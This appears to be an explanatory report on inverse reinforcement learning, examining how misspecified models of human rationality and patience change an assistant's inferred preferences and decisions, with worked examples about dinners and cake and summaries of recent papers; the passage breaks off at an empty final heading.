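# Which errors in modeling human rationality change an assistant's decisions

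## How an assistant infers what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. It dates from the late 1990s and is useful because people struggle to write down a goal that a machine can satisfy only in the ways they intended. Letting the machine watch them is often easier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies Google Maps as the largest published application. Researchers there estimated travellers' taste in routes from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

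To infer what a person wants from what they do, an assistant needs an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. A driver who takes the slow coast road may like the view, or may not know about the motorway. This assumption is called the human model, and it gives the probability of each action given the person's preferences. Real people are more complicated than any model of them, so the human model is always partly wrong. It is misspecified when no setting of the unknown preferences would make it match how the person behaves. Depending on the mismatch, the assistant may still do what it should, or it may do the opposite.

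### Rewards, policies and discounting

Each evening, Nora either cooks or orders takeaway. Cooking is a chore, but it leaves her leftovers for the next day. The standard model of her situation is a Markov decision process. It specifies the states she can be in (what is in the fridge, how tired she is), the actions open to her, and the probability of each next state given the present state and her action. Earlier events affect these probabilities only through the present state.

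A reward function represents what Nora wants by assigning a number to each state or transition. Say cooking is worth 1 to her tonight, takeaway 2, and leftovers from cooking 2.5 tomorrow. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. If γ is 0.8 per day and nothing else differs between the two plans, cooking is worth 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3 and takeaway is worth 2, so Nora should cook.

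A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Cook unless the fridge is empty" is a policy. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

### What one choice reveals

Nora does not always do the better thing, and a usable human model has to allow for that. The commonest choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

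P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Here s is the state, a the action and R the reward function. Q\*(s, a) is the discounted reward Nora can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterward. The rationality level β sets how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same formula but assume the person chooses perfectly and responds to temporary influences the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random.

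Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from behaviour to preferences. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the current form of the method, which goes back to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

D is the observed behaviour, P(R) is what the assistant believed about the reward function beforehand, and P(D | R) comes from the human model.

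Nora's assistant is 80% confident that she values leftovers at 2.5 rather than at nothing. Tonight she orders takeaway, which is worth 2 to her. The alternative is worth 3 if she values leftovers and 1 if she doesn't, so with β at 1 she would order takeaway 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Her order therefore multiplies the odds that she doesn't value leftovers by about 2.7, and the assistant's belief that she doesn't rises from 20% to 40%.

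A person's choice can also give the assistant too little information to be useful. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. The robot assumes the person places blocks as if working alone. The most informative block the person can place is the only good move for the intended shape and one of two equally good moves for the other, so it can at most double the odds the robot gives the intended shape. If the robot starts out giving that shape a probability below one third, no single placement can raise it above one half, however rational the robot assumes the person to be, and the robot finishes the wrong shape.

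### Learning first, or learning while helping

The obvious way to use reward inference is to first estimate the reward function, then build a policy that maximizes it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, works this way. Developers fit a reward function to annotators' judgements of the model's answers, then train the model towards answers that score well.

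An assistance game puts both stages into one interaction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines it as a cooperative game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the person acts. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. Because its reward depends on θ, the robot has a reason to ask, to wait, or, in a variant called the off-switch game, to let the person turn it off.

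An office-supplies example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how the arrangement makes it harder to model the human correctly. A person can make any mix of two paperclips or staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. They also prove that once the robot acts alone, it does best by maximizing reward for the average θ under its beliefs.

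Suppose the true θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Someone acting only for immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes that θ could be anywhere below one half, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later, so a sensible person departs from the "expert" behaviour the robot expects because the robot is watching.

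### Why the assistant cannot just learn the human model too

An assistant cannot correct a wrong human model just by learning it together with the preferences, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Nora would order takeaway if she did not care about leftovers, but also if she valued them at 2.5 and discounted tomorrow by a factor of 0.3, since cooking would then be worth only 1.75 to her.

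*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates two problems. The first is that several reward functions can fit the same policy even when the human model is correct, and the second is that the human model can be wrong. The first problem can often be solved. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, but the proof assumes the human model is correct.

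*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an assistant can't reliably infer what a person wants from behavior alone, even if it favors simpler explanations. The same behavior fits many combinations of preferences and decision-making processes, and wrong combinations can be as simple as the right one, so the assistant also needs assumptions about how the person's choices relate to their preferences.

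1. Describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. Give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy in every situation, so that further watching adds nothing. A pair is a candidate explanation if p applied to R yields that policy.

2. Any reward function whatever belongs to some candidate pair. Just choose a planner that outputs the observed policy no matter what reward it receives. Behaviour on its own therefore rules out no preferences at all. And an assistant that has to act on this evidence cannot protect itself: whatever policy it follows, under some reward function its regret (the value it loses by not acting optimally) is at least half of the worst regret possible.

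3. Scientists usually escape this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any candidate pair must contain the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

4. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and merely behaves this way. In another, the person wants at each moment exactly the action they take, and is perfectly rational. In the last, the person hates every action they take and unfailingly picks the worst. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of these.

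5. For any pair, including the true one, there is a mirror image in which both the reward function and the planner change sign. The two reversals cancel, the behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. Simplicity cannot tell a person who wants something from a person who wants its opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

6. The true pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to record how strong each bias is and in which circumstances, and people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as irrational. A preference for simplicity then leads the assistant away from the truth.

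Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step, step 6, as a conjecture. The earlier steps depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the right answer is a single character long. But step 5 is a serious problem even without step 6. An assistant that gives equal weight to a reward function and its negative has an average reward of zero for everything, so it has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

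Other measures of simplicity do not make the idea work. Counting the program's running time leaves the absurd pairs about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complicated excludes those three pairs but allows mixtures of them. Looking inside the person's head would be more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either because she wants the money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his manner that he will win. She acts the same way in both cases but thinks differently, so examining her thinking could show which motive she has. That would require knowing which part of her thinking is about the cards and which is about Bob, and nobody knows this for a human brain.

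A more recent result reaches a similar conclusion without such contrived planners. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly picks among options of unknown quality and learns from the outcomes, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose a diner remembers 30% of bad restaurant meals as good ones. At a restaurant that is good half the time, this diner makes every sequence of choices with the same probability as an accurate diner at a restaurant that is good 65% of the time. The observer can't do better than chance at telling the two apart, however long it watches. It can do better by intervening. If it forces a run of bad outcomes, an accurate learner gives up on the option, while someone with a strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about things they already trust, keeps choosing it. This test can detect confirmation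 bias but may miss a fixed distortion of memory. It is still unknown whether watching alone could ever reveal a confirmation bias.

People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. An assistant can still learn a good deal about someone's biases, and it could start from Boltzmann rationality and adjust. But part of its human model has to come from outside the data, and nobody should expect that part to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think an error-free model is unrealistic except perhaps in narrow domains.

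### Wrong predictions, wrong rewards, wrong actions

An error in an assistant's model of a person can worsen its predictions of what the person will do, the reward function it infers, or the action it takes. Often the error worsens only some of these.

To make it possible to infer rewards from behaviour, economists commonly assume a value for the reward of one reference action in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that if the assumed values are wrong, the model still reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, but its estimated rewards are false and may mislead once the environment changes.

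A human model that makes better predictions does not necessarily produce a better assistant. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used eight different human models to train assistants that help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The models that best predicted real players' next moves had learned only to imitate them. The best of these had a prediction error of 1.89 for people building alone, compared with 1.98 for a model that combined imitation with planning. But the imitation model's small mistakes accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built 41% of a house, compared with 75% for the planning model and 80% for real people. The planning models seemed to produce better assistants, at least when tested with the other simulated players.

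The distance between the inferred reward and the true reward does not reliably predict how well an assistant will act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured a navigating robot's regret, the mismatch between the behaviour implied by the inferred and true rewards, and the numerical distance between those rewards. They found relatively little correlation among the three measures.

For example, suppose Nora's assistant must either order ingredients for tomorrow's dinner or book a takeaway. The two possible mistakes are equally bad, so it books the takeaway only if it is more than 50% sure that she does not care for leftovers. With β at 1, it is 40% sure and orders ingredients. With β at 0.5, it would be 29% sure and would still order ingredients. With β at 3, it would be 83% sure and would book the takeaway. Both changes to β distort the assistant's belief about Nora, but only the increase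 to 3 changes its action. The rest of this report covers errors that change the assistant's action.

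## How an error in the human model reaches a decision

Nora's assistant orders a takeaway once it is more than 50% sure that she does not like leftovers. That 50% is a decision boundary, a belief at which two actions are equally good and on either side of which a different action is best. Boundaries arise because the expected value of an action is an average over the things a person might want, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is. These averages change smoothly as the assistant's beliefs change, and the best action changes only where one average overtakes another. An error in the human model, even one that badly distorts the assistant's belief, does not change its decision if the belief stays on the correct side of every boundary.

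If the error moves the belief across a boundary, the loss is the difference in value between the action the assistant takes and the one it should have taken. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for choices between two options in *When Does a Skill Add Value?* They study when to give an AI agent a "skill", a set of written instructions that sometimes helps with a task and sometimes hinders it. Their program estimates how much the skill would change the agent's chance of success and supplies it if the estimate is above a threshold. When the program decides wrongly, the true gain and the estimated gain are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is the distance from the true gain to the threshold, so it cannot exceed the error in the estimate. With the threshold at zero, withholding a skill that would have raised success from 50% to 51% loses one percentage point, while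 withholding one that would have raised it to 70% loses twenty.

The same wrong model can be harmless for one decision and bad for another. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) describes a statistician who fits a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) to data from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail and no negative values. With enough data, the estimated mean will be accurate, but the estimated chance of a value falling in a particular range may be very inaccurate. If the true mean is 1, for example, the fitted curve gives a 16% chance of a negative value.

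### A biscuit now or cake later

Suppose a person can have a biscuit now, worth 1 unit to them, or cake three steps later, worth θ units. The assistant thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. It assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and γ = 0.9. The person takes the biscuit. The assistant can then immediately give them either a biscuit or cake.

1. Three steps of waiting multiply the value of the cake by 0.9³ = 0.729. At the moment of choice, the cake is worth 2.19 if θ is 3 and 0.36 if θ is 0.5.

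2. With two options, the Boltzmann formula gives the chance of taking the biscuit as 1 / (1 + exp(β × (value of cake − value of biscuit))). That is 0.085 if θ is 3 and 0.781 if θ is 0.5.

3. The odds were equal beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the chance that θ is 3 is now 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.781), or about 0.10.

4. Expected θ is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.75. The biscuit is worth 1, so the assistant hands over another biscuit, with a decision margin of 0.25.

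The boundary lies where expected θ equals 1, which happens when the chance that θ is 3 reaches 20%. Wrong values of β often leave the assistant on the same side. It would put the chance at 17% if it assumed β = 1.5 and at 1% if it assumed β = 4, and it would choose the biscuit in both cases. No overestimate of β can change this choice, because the more reliable the person is, the more strongly their choice of the biscuit counts against the cake. The choice flips only if the assumed β falls below about 1.3. At β = 1, the assistant expects the cake to be worth 1.16 and gives it to the person, which loses 0.25 if the person's β is really 2.

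A mistake about patience does more damage here. If the person's γ is really 0.5, waiting three steps multiplies the value of the cake by 0.125. Even a person with θ = 3 would then take the biscuit 78% of the time, compared with 87% for a person with θ = 0.5. Taking the biscuit is therefore almost no evidence about θ, and the probability that θ is 3 should fall only to 47%. Expected θ is then 1.68, so the assistant should hand over the cake. An assistant that assumes γ = 0.9 hands over the biscuit instead and loses 0.68.

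The assistant's mistake about γ starts to cause a loss when the person's true γ falls below about 0.83. The loss is small just below that point, about 0.1 at a true γ of 0.8. If the person's β instead stays fixed at 2 and the assistant's assumed β falls, there is no loss until the assumed β reaches 1.3, where the loss jumps to 0.25.

### How much error a decision can absorb

A short argument limits the damage in general. Let Q(a) be the value of action a under the correct model, and Q̂(a) the assistant's estimate of it. Let ε be the largest error in any of these estimates. Write a\* for the action that is really best and â for the one the assistant picks. Then

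Q(a\*) ≤ Q̂(a\*) + ε ≤ Q̂(â) + ε ≤ Q(â) + 2ε.

The outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because the assistant picks the action with the highest estimate. Regret is therefore at most 2ε, as Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) prove in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*.

Any wrong choice also loses at least the decision margin, the gap in value between the best action and the next best. An error ε smaller than half this margin therefore cannot change the assistant's action, because a wrong choice would lose more than the 2ε that the bound allows.

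In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand uses this to explain why programs often act almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. He simulated a walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Each round of computation reduced the error in the estimates by about 5% and the loss from acting on them by about 9%.

Half the margin is a safe limit for the error, but some decisions stay the same under larger errors. In the biscuit example, the assistant knows exactly what the biscuit is worth, so only its estimate of the cake can be wrong, and that error can be as large as the whole margin without changing the choice. Assuming β = 1.5 raises the estimated value of the cake by 0.17, which is more than half the margin of 0.25 but less than all of it, so the choice doesn't change. With the wrong γ, the estimate is too low by 0.94. The cake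 is really better than the biscuit by 0.68, but the estimate puts it 0.25 below, so the assistant chooses the biscuit and the loss is 0.68.

An assistant cannot observe the true margin, but the same argument works with the margin it estimates. If the estimated margin is more than 2ε, the assistant's chosen action is the best one. However, ε, the limit on the error, is hard to know. Nothing in a human model that wrongly assumes patience shows that its value for the cake is off by 0.94, so the assistant has to get ε from another source.

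Errors do most harm when they are about as large as the margin in value between the best action and the next best. If the margin is much larger than the error, the assistant still chooses correctly, and if it is much smaller, a wrong choice does little harm. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes this point about noisy value estimates. It also warns that when a program computes the value of one state from its estimates for later states, bias can spread until even a clearly inferior action looks best.

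The bound also grows when an assistant makes many decisions in a row. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn show that total regret is the average loss per decision, over the states the assistant visits, divided by 1 − γ. Here γ is the discount rate in the assistant's own planning. The limit of 2ε becomes 2ε / (1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

### When the assistant chooses an amount

Now suppose the assistant decides how much cake to cut. An amount x is worth θx to the person, minus x²/2 for spoiled appetite. If m is the assistant's expectation of θ, the expected value is mx − x²/2, which is highest at x = m. This choice has no margin, since a slightly larger or smaller slice is always nearly as good. Any error in m changes the slice, but a small error reduces its value to the person very little.

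A Taylor expansion shows why. Let U(x) be the true expected value of amount x, x\* the best amount, and d the assistant's deviation from it:

U(x\* + d) = U(x\*) + U′(x\*)d + ½U″(x\*)d² + …

The slope U′(x\*) is zero at the top of a smooth peak, so the term in d disappears and the loss is about ½|U″(x\*)|d². When d is proportional to the error in the human model, halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. For the cake, U″ is −1 and the loss is exactly half the square of the error in m. The table applies this to the errors from the biscuit example.

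| Person | Assistant assumes | Correct expected θ | Assistant's expected θ | Loss when choosing biscuit or cake | Loss when choosing an amount of cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 0.9 | β = 4, γ = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.02 |
| β = 2, γ = 0.9 | β = 1.5, γ = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.01 |
| β = 2, γ = 0.9 | β = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| β = 2, γ = 0.5 | β = 2, γ = 0.9 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

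Wang, Blanchet and Glynn prove a more general version, which doesn't need an exact formula for the value. Suppose the true value falls by at least gd² at distance d from the best action, and the assistant's error changes by at most Λ per unit of distance between actions. The loss from choosing an action at distance d is then at least gd² and at most Λd, so d is at most Λ/g and the loss is at most Λ²/g. Only differences in the error between actions affect the choice, so an assistant that overestimates every action's value by the same amount still chooses correctly.

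The square rule applies only when value has a smooth peak inside the range of possible actions. If the person wants more cake than there is, the best available choice is all of it, and value is still rising at that point, so cutting slightly too little loses value in proportion to the shortfall.

### Small mistakes with large effects on others

A flat peak limits the loss only for the person whose value it describes. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that mistakes that barely hurt the people making them can have first-order effects on everyone else, meaning effects proportional to the mistake and not to its square. If V(x) is the value to someone else, there is usually no reason for V to peak at x\* too, so its slope there is generally not zero and the effect on them is about V′(x\*)d. In the cake example, a deviation of 0.1 lowers the person's own value by 0.005.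 Someone whose value has a slope of 1 at that point gains or loses 0.1, twenty times as much. Akerlof and Yellen mainly applied this to firms that leave their prices alone after the money supply changes. Each firm loses very little, but together they can noticeably change output and employment.

In *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, Hassan and Mertens (2011) model a stock market in which households share small errors about the economy's future productivity. When households are slightly too optimistic, they buy more stocks and prices rise. Other households take the rise as a sign of good news and buy too, which pushes prices up further and makes them less informative. With the model fitted to economic data, a household would gain only 0.13% of its lifetime consumption by avoiding its own errors. The errors of all households together cost society 5.31% of consumption, about forty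 times as much. This result depends on households making the same errors at the same time. An assistant that used one human model for millions of people could produce that kind of shared error, even if each user barely noticed.

Flat peaks also make preferences harder to infer. Someone who doesn't mind losing 0.005 may take 0.1 more or less cake than is best for them, and an assistant that expects exact optimization will mistake this for a difference in taste. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (2012) finds the same problem in research on how taxes affect the amount people work. Ignoring the tax changes in these studies typically cost people less than 1% of their earnings. Some people who didn't respond may have cared about their pay but decided that adjusting wasn't worth the trouble.

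### Errors in things the decision does not use

A model can also be wrong about things that don't affect the choice. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments suggested that the human model that predicts best does not necessarily produce the best assistant. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested the relation between prediction and action more directly. Their models predict a small artificial world rather than a person, so they could control exactly where the errors occurred.

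Wang, Fan and Huang used a world in which an agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe two on-off signals and two wandering objects that affect nothing. The researchers made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and also trained seven neural networks. A standard planner used each model to look a few moves ahead, took the most promising move, and planned again.

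They prove three propositions about this setting:

1. Two models that agree on the relevant numbers lead to identical behaviour, whatever they predict about the rest.

2. Total prediction error cannot reliably rank models. Two models can have almost the same total error while one leads to much better results than the other.

3. The planner rounds positions to the nearest grid cell, so an error too small to change the cell has no effect on the action. This is a decision margin in another form.

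The experiments fit all three. Adding noise to the irrelevant numbers raised total error from 0.020 to 1.864, but the agent still reached the goal 97% of the time. Two other models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise only on irrelevant numbers, but 37% of the time with the model that had most of its noise on relevant numbers. Success stayed at 97% with relevant noise of up to 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3.

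Across all 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. The correlation was −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Part of this difference is built in, because the planner ignores the irrelevant numbers. The size of the gap is still informative because developers commonly judge such models by total error.

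The task determines which errors matter. Wang, Fan and Huang took two models, each with noise on a different on-off signal, and both succeeded 97% of the time. They then changed the task so that one signal showed which of two goals was safe. The model with noise on that signal fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower than the other model's. An assistant's human model could fail in the same way when the assistant is given a new task.

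Measuring only the relevant error did not work for the seven trained networks. The one with the lowest relevant error reached the goal just 4% of the time, because it had learned to ignore the irrelevant numbers and its predictions became inaccurate over several steps. A separate network, trained only on random moves, had small average errors but never reached the goal. It had rarely seen the agent pick up the key and never learned that the agent would then be carrying it.

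It was also hard to discover from data which numbers mattered. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried, they put about 40% of the weight on numbers that had no effect, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Adding just one irrelevant number to the correct six weakened the correlation among the 48 controlled models from −0.98 to −0.45.

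## Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are

Developers usually guess the rationality level β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used a single value for every kind of feedback. Skalse and Abate worked out in general which errors in a human model leave the inferred preferences good enough to act on. An error in β does the least harm of the errors they studied, but this result depends on conditions that a working assistant rarely meets.

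### What counts as a harmless error

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function that takes a reward function and returns the behaviour it should lead to. Call the assistant's model f, and the way the person really turns wants into behaviour g. The person wants R\*, so the assistant sees g(R\*). It then looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

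f(R_H) = g(R\*).

If f is wrong, R_H will usually differ from R\*, but the difference may not matter. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R\*. They also require that f, if correct, would recover a reward function equivalent to R\*, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

They use two meanings of "equivalent":

- **Same optimal policies.** R_H and R\* agree on what is best. This is enough for an assistant that can always do the best thing.
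- **Same policy ordering.** R_H and R\* rank every policy in the same order, from best to worst. An assistant needs this when the best policy is unavailable and it has to choose among the rest.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same policy ordering in an environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes.

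*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 1 when Nora has leftovers in the fridge and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.8. Cooking now earns her an extra 0.8 tonight. Tomorrow she eats the leftovers and loses 1, which is 0.8 when discounted to tonight, so the two cancel. Over any sequence of states, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

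*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a takeaway is equally likely to arrive hot or cold, rewards of 4 and 0 lead to the same ranking of actions as rewards of 3 and 1, because both pairs average 2.

These changes also determine which errors in a model are harmless. If someone wants R\* but behaves exactly as f predicts for a person with an equivalent reward function, the assistant infers that equivalent function and does no worse. Skalse and Abate prove that misjudging a person's behavior is harmless only in this case.

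### What the standard models tolerate

They apply this test to three common human models and get four results.

1. A Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the person's most likely action in every state is a best action. (Where several actions are equally good, the person must be equally likely to take each.)
2. A Boltzmann model recovers the right policy ordering if and only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, with any β above zero.
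3. A model of perfect optimality tolerates no error at all, and even when it is correct it can't recover the policy ordering, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.
4. A maximum causal entropy model recovers the right policy ordering only if its single error is in α, the weight it gives to randomness. This model describes a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

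The second result follows from the Boltzmann formula, in which β appears only multiplied by Q\*. Doubling every reward doubles Q\*, so a person with β = 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who wants everything twice as much. If the true level is β and the assistant assumes β̂, it infers

R_H = (β / β̂) R\*,

give or take some potential shaping and redistribution, which have no effect on Boltzmann behaviour. The assistant gets the strength of every preference wrong by the same factor, and the ranking survives.

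Suppose Nora now has three dinner options, and values cooking at 3, takeaway at 2 and toast at 0. The assistant assumes β = 1, sets the value of toast to 0, and watches her long enough to know her exact choice probabilities. It then infers the value of each other dinner as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of toast.

| How often Nora picks cooking, takeaway, toast | Inferred values | Best dinner right? | Whole ordering right? |
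|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 33%, 12% (Boltzmann, β = 0.5) | 1.5, 1.0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 2.3, 2.2, 0 | Yes | No |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.7, −1.1, 0 | Yes | No |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 1.4, 1.6, 0 | No | No |

In the top row the assistant overestimates β by a factor of two, so it halves every value and changes nothing else.

If the person chooses the three dinners 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, the assistant ranks them correctly but misjudges how far apart their values are. It therefore prefers takeaway every night to a policy of cooking on 80% of nights and having toast on the others. It values takeaway at 2.2 and the mixed policy at 1.8, but their true values are 2 and 2.4.

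With choices of 60%, 10% and 30%, the assistant still cooks, which is right. But if it runs out of ingredients, it will serve toast and lose 2. If Nora orders takeaway more often than she cooks, even though she would be better off cooking, the assistant will conclude that takeaway is best whatever the value of β.

Now suppose the assistant assumes that Nora is perfectly rational. Over the months it sees her eat each of the three dinners. A perfectly rational person would do that only if the three were equally good, so the assistant concludes that she doesn't care which one she eats. Under the optimality model, every action a person takes counts as one of her best options, so if she ever chooses by mistake, the assistant will be wrong about what is best for her.

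The maximum causal entropy model fails the first test that Boltzmann models pass, because it describes someone who accounts for their own future randomness when planning. Such a person may often take a worse action because it leaves more options open later. Skalse and Abate could not find a simple description of the errors under which this model still gives the right optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate's result allows a person's β to depend on what the person wants, but β must be the same in every state. If Nora chooses carefully at breakfast and carelessly at midnight, an assistant that assumes one β will still find her optimal policy, but it may misjudge how much she values a good breakfast compared with a good midnight snack. The result also covers only errors in β. A wrong discount rate, for example, can change which policy looks best.

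In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate argue that tolerance for this kind of error extends beyond the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a human model's predictions change smoothly with the reward function but ignore how strong the preferences are. Shrinking a person's rewards towards zero would then leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. Because everyone's rewards shrink to the same zero, the model would have to predict the same behaviour for everyone. A useful smooth model therefore has to respond to the strength of preferences. Since strength doesn't affect the ranking, the model can usually tolerate an error about it.

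### When the assistant has seen only a few choices

These theorems assume the assistant has unlimited data from one source. They don't account for its prior beliefs, and they guarantee the ranking only in the environment where it observed the person.

The biscuit example shows how much the amount of data matters. An assistant that assumed β = 1 for a person with β = 2 wrongly handed over the cake, even though Skalse and Abate's results imply that an error in β should be harmless. The assistant had seen only one choice and had started with a belief that made cake look attractive. If the person had taken the biscuit a second time, the assistant's estimate of the cake's value would have fallen from 1.16 to 0.78, and it would have handed over the biscuit.

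With little data, β̂ controls how much each choice outweighs the assistant's prior beliefs. At β̂ = 0, the assistant learns nothing. As β̂ grows very large, a single choice rules out every reward function under which that choice was suboptimal. Underestimating β therefore makes the assistant learn slowly, while overestimating it makes the assistant treat the person's mistakes as expressions of what they want.

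Ghosal and colleagues compared the two in simulation. Their robot had to learn which coloured squares a person wanted it to cross in a small grid, from 1,000 candidate reward functions. The simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, or emergency stops, which halt the robot partway along its route. The robot received five pieces of feedback and then followed the policy that was best for its average inferred reward. The researchers measured its regret under three ways of setting β̂:

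- a default of 1,
- a value fitted in advance, by telling the simulated person what to want under four practice reward functions and asking for feedback five times on each,
- the true value.

The fitted value of β did about as well as the true one. The default value was too high for very noisy people and did much worse with them. It did little harm when people were more rational than the default implied. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a developer who can't measure β should guess low.

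Their explanation depends on how the assistant interprets a person's mistakes. Suppose a person makes a choice worth δ less to them than the best option. Under the true reward function, the assistant's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂δ), which shrinks exponentially as β̂ rises. If Nora really valued leftovers, her takeaway order in the first section was such a mistake, with δ = 1. An assistant with β̂ = 0.5 gives a person who values leftovers a 38% chance of ordering takeaway. With β̂ = 3 the chance is only 5%, and with β̂ = 10 it is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake is enough for the assistant to conclude that she doesn't care about leftovers.

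The other half of the explanation is that a low β̂ does little harm when the person makes no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the true reward function then fits the data as well as any other, whatever β̂ is. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is too strong. If Nora always picks the dinner that is better by 1, an assistant with β̂ = 1 gives each of her choices a probability of 73% under her true preferences but 99% under preferences five times as strong, so the exaggerated reward function fits better. But it usually leads the assistant to the same action, so a low β̂ still does little harm.

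Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a different learning method. They chose four values of β, ranging from nearly random to nearly perfect behaviour, and trained their system with every combination of true and assumed value, repeating the experiment 30 times. They measured how much less probability the system put on the best action than the demonstrator did. With only one demonstration, the system did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, assuming a value close to the true one mattered more, but a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate.

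Underestimating how reliable a person's choices are is not always safe. In the biscuit example, only an underestimate could cause a loss, because it made the assistant ignore good evidence against the cake. An underestimate keeps the assistant closer to its initial beliefs, which is harmful when those beliefs are wrong and the person is reliable. Ghosal and colleagues' argument assumes a uniform prior, which gives every candidate reward function the same probability and so biases the assistant less towards any one mistake.

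### When the errors are not random

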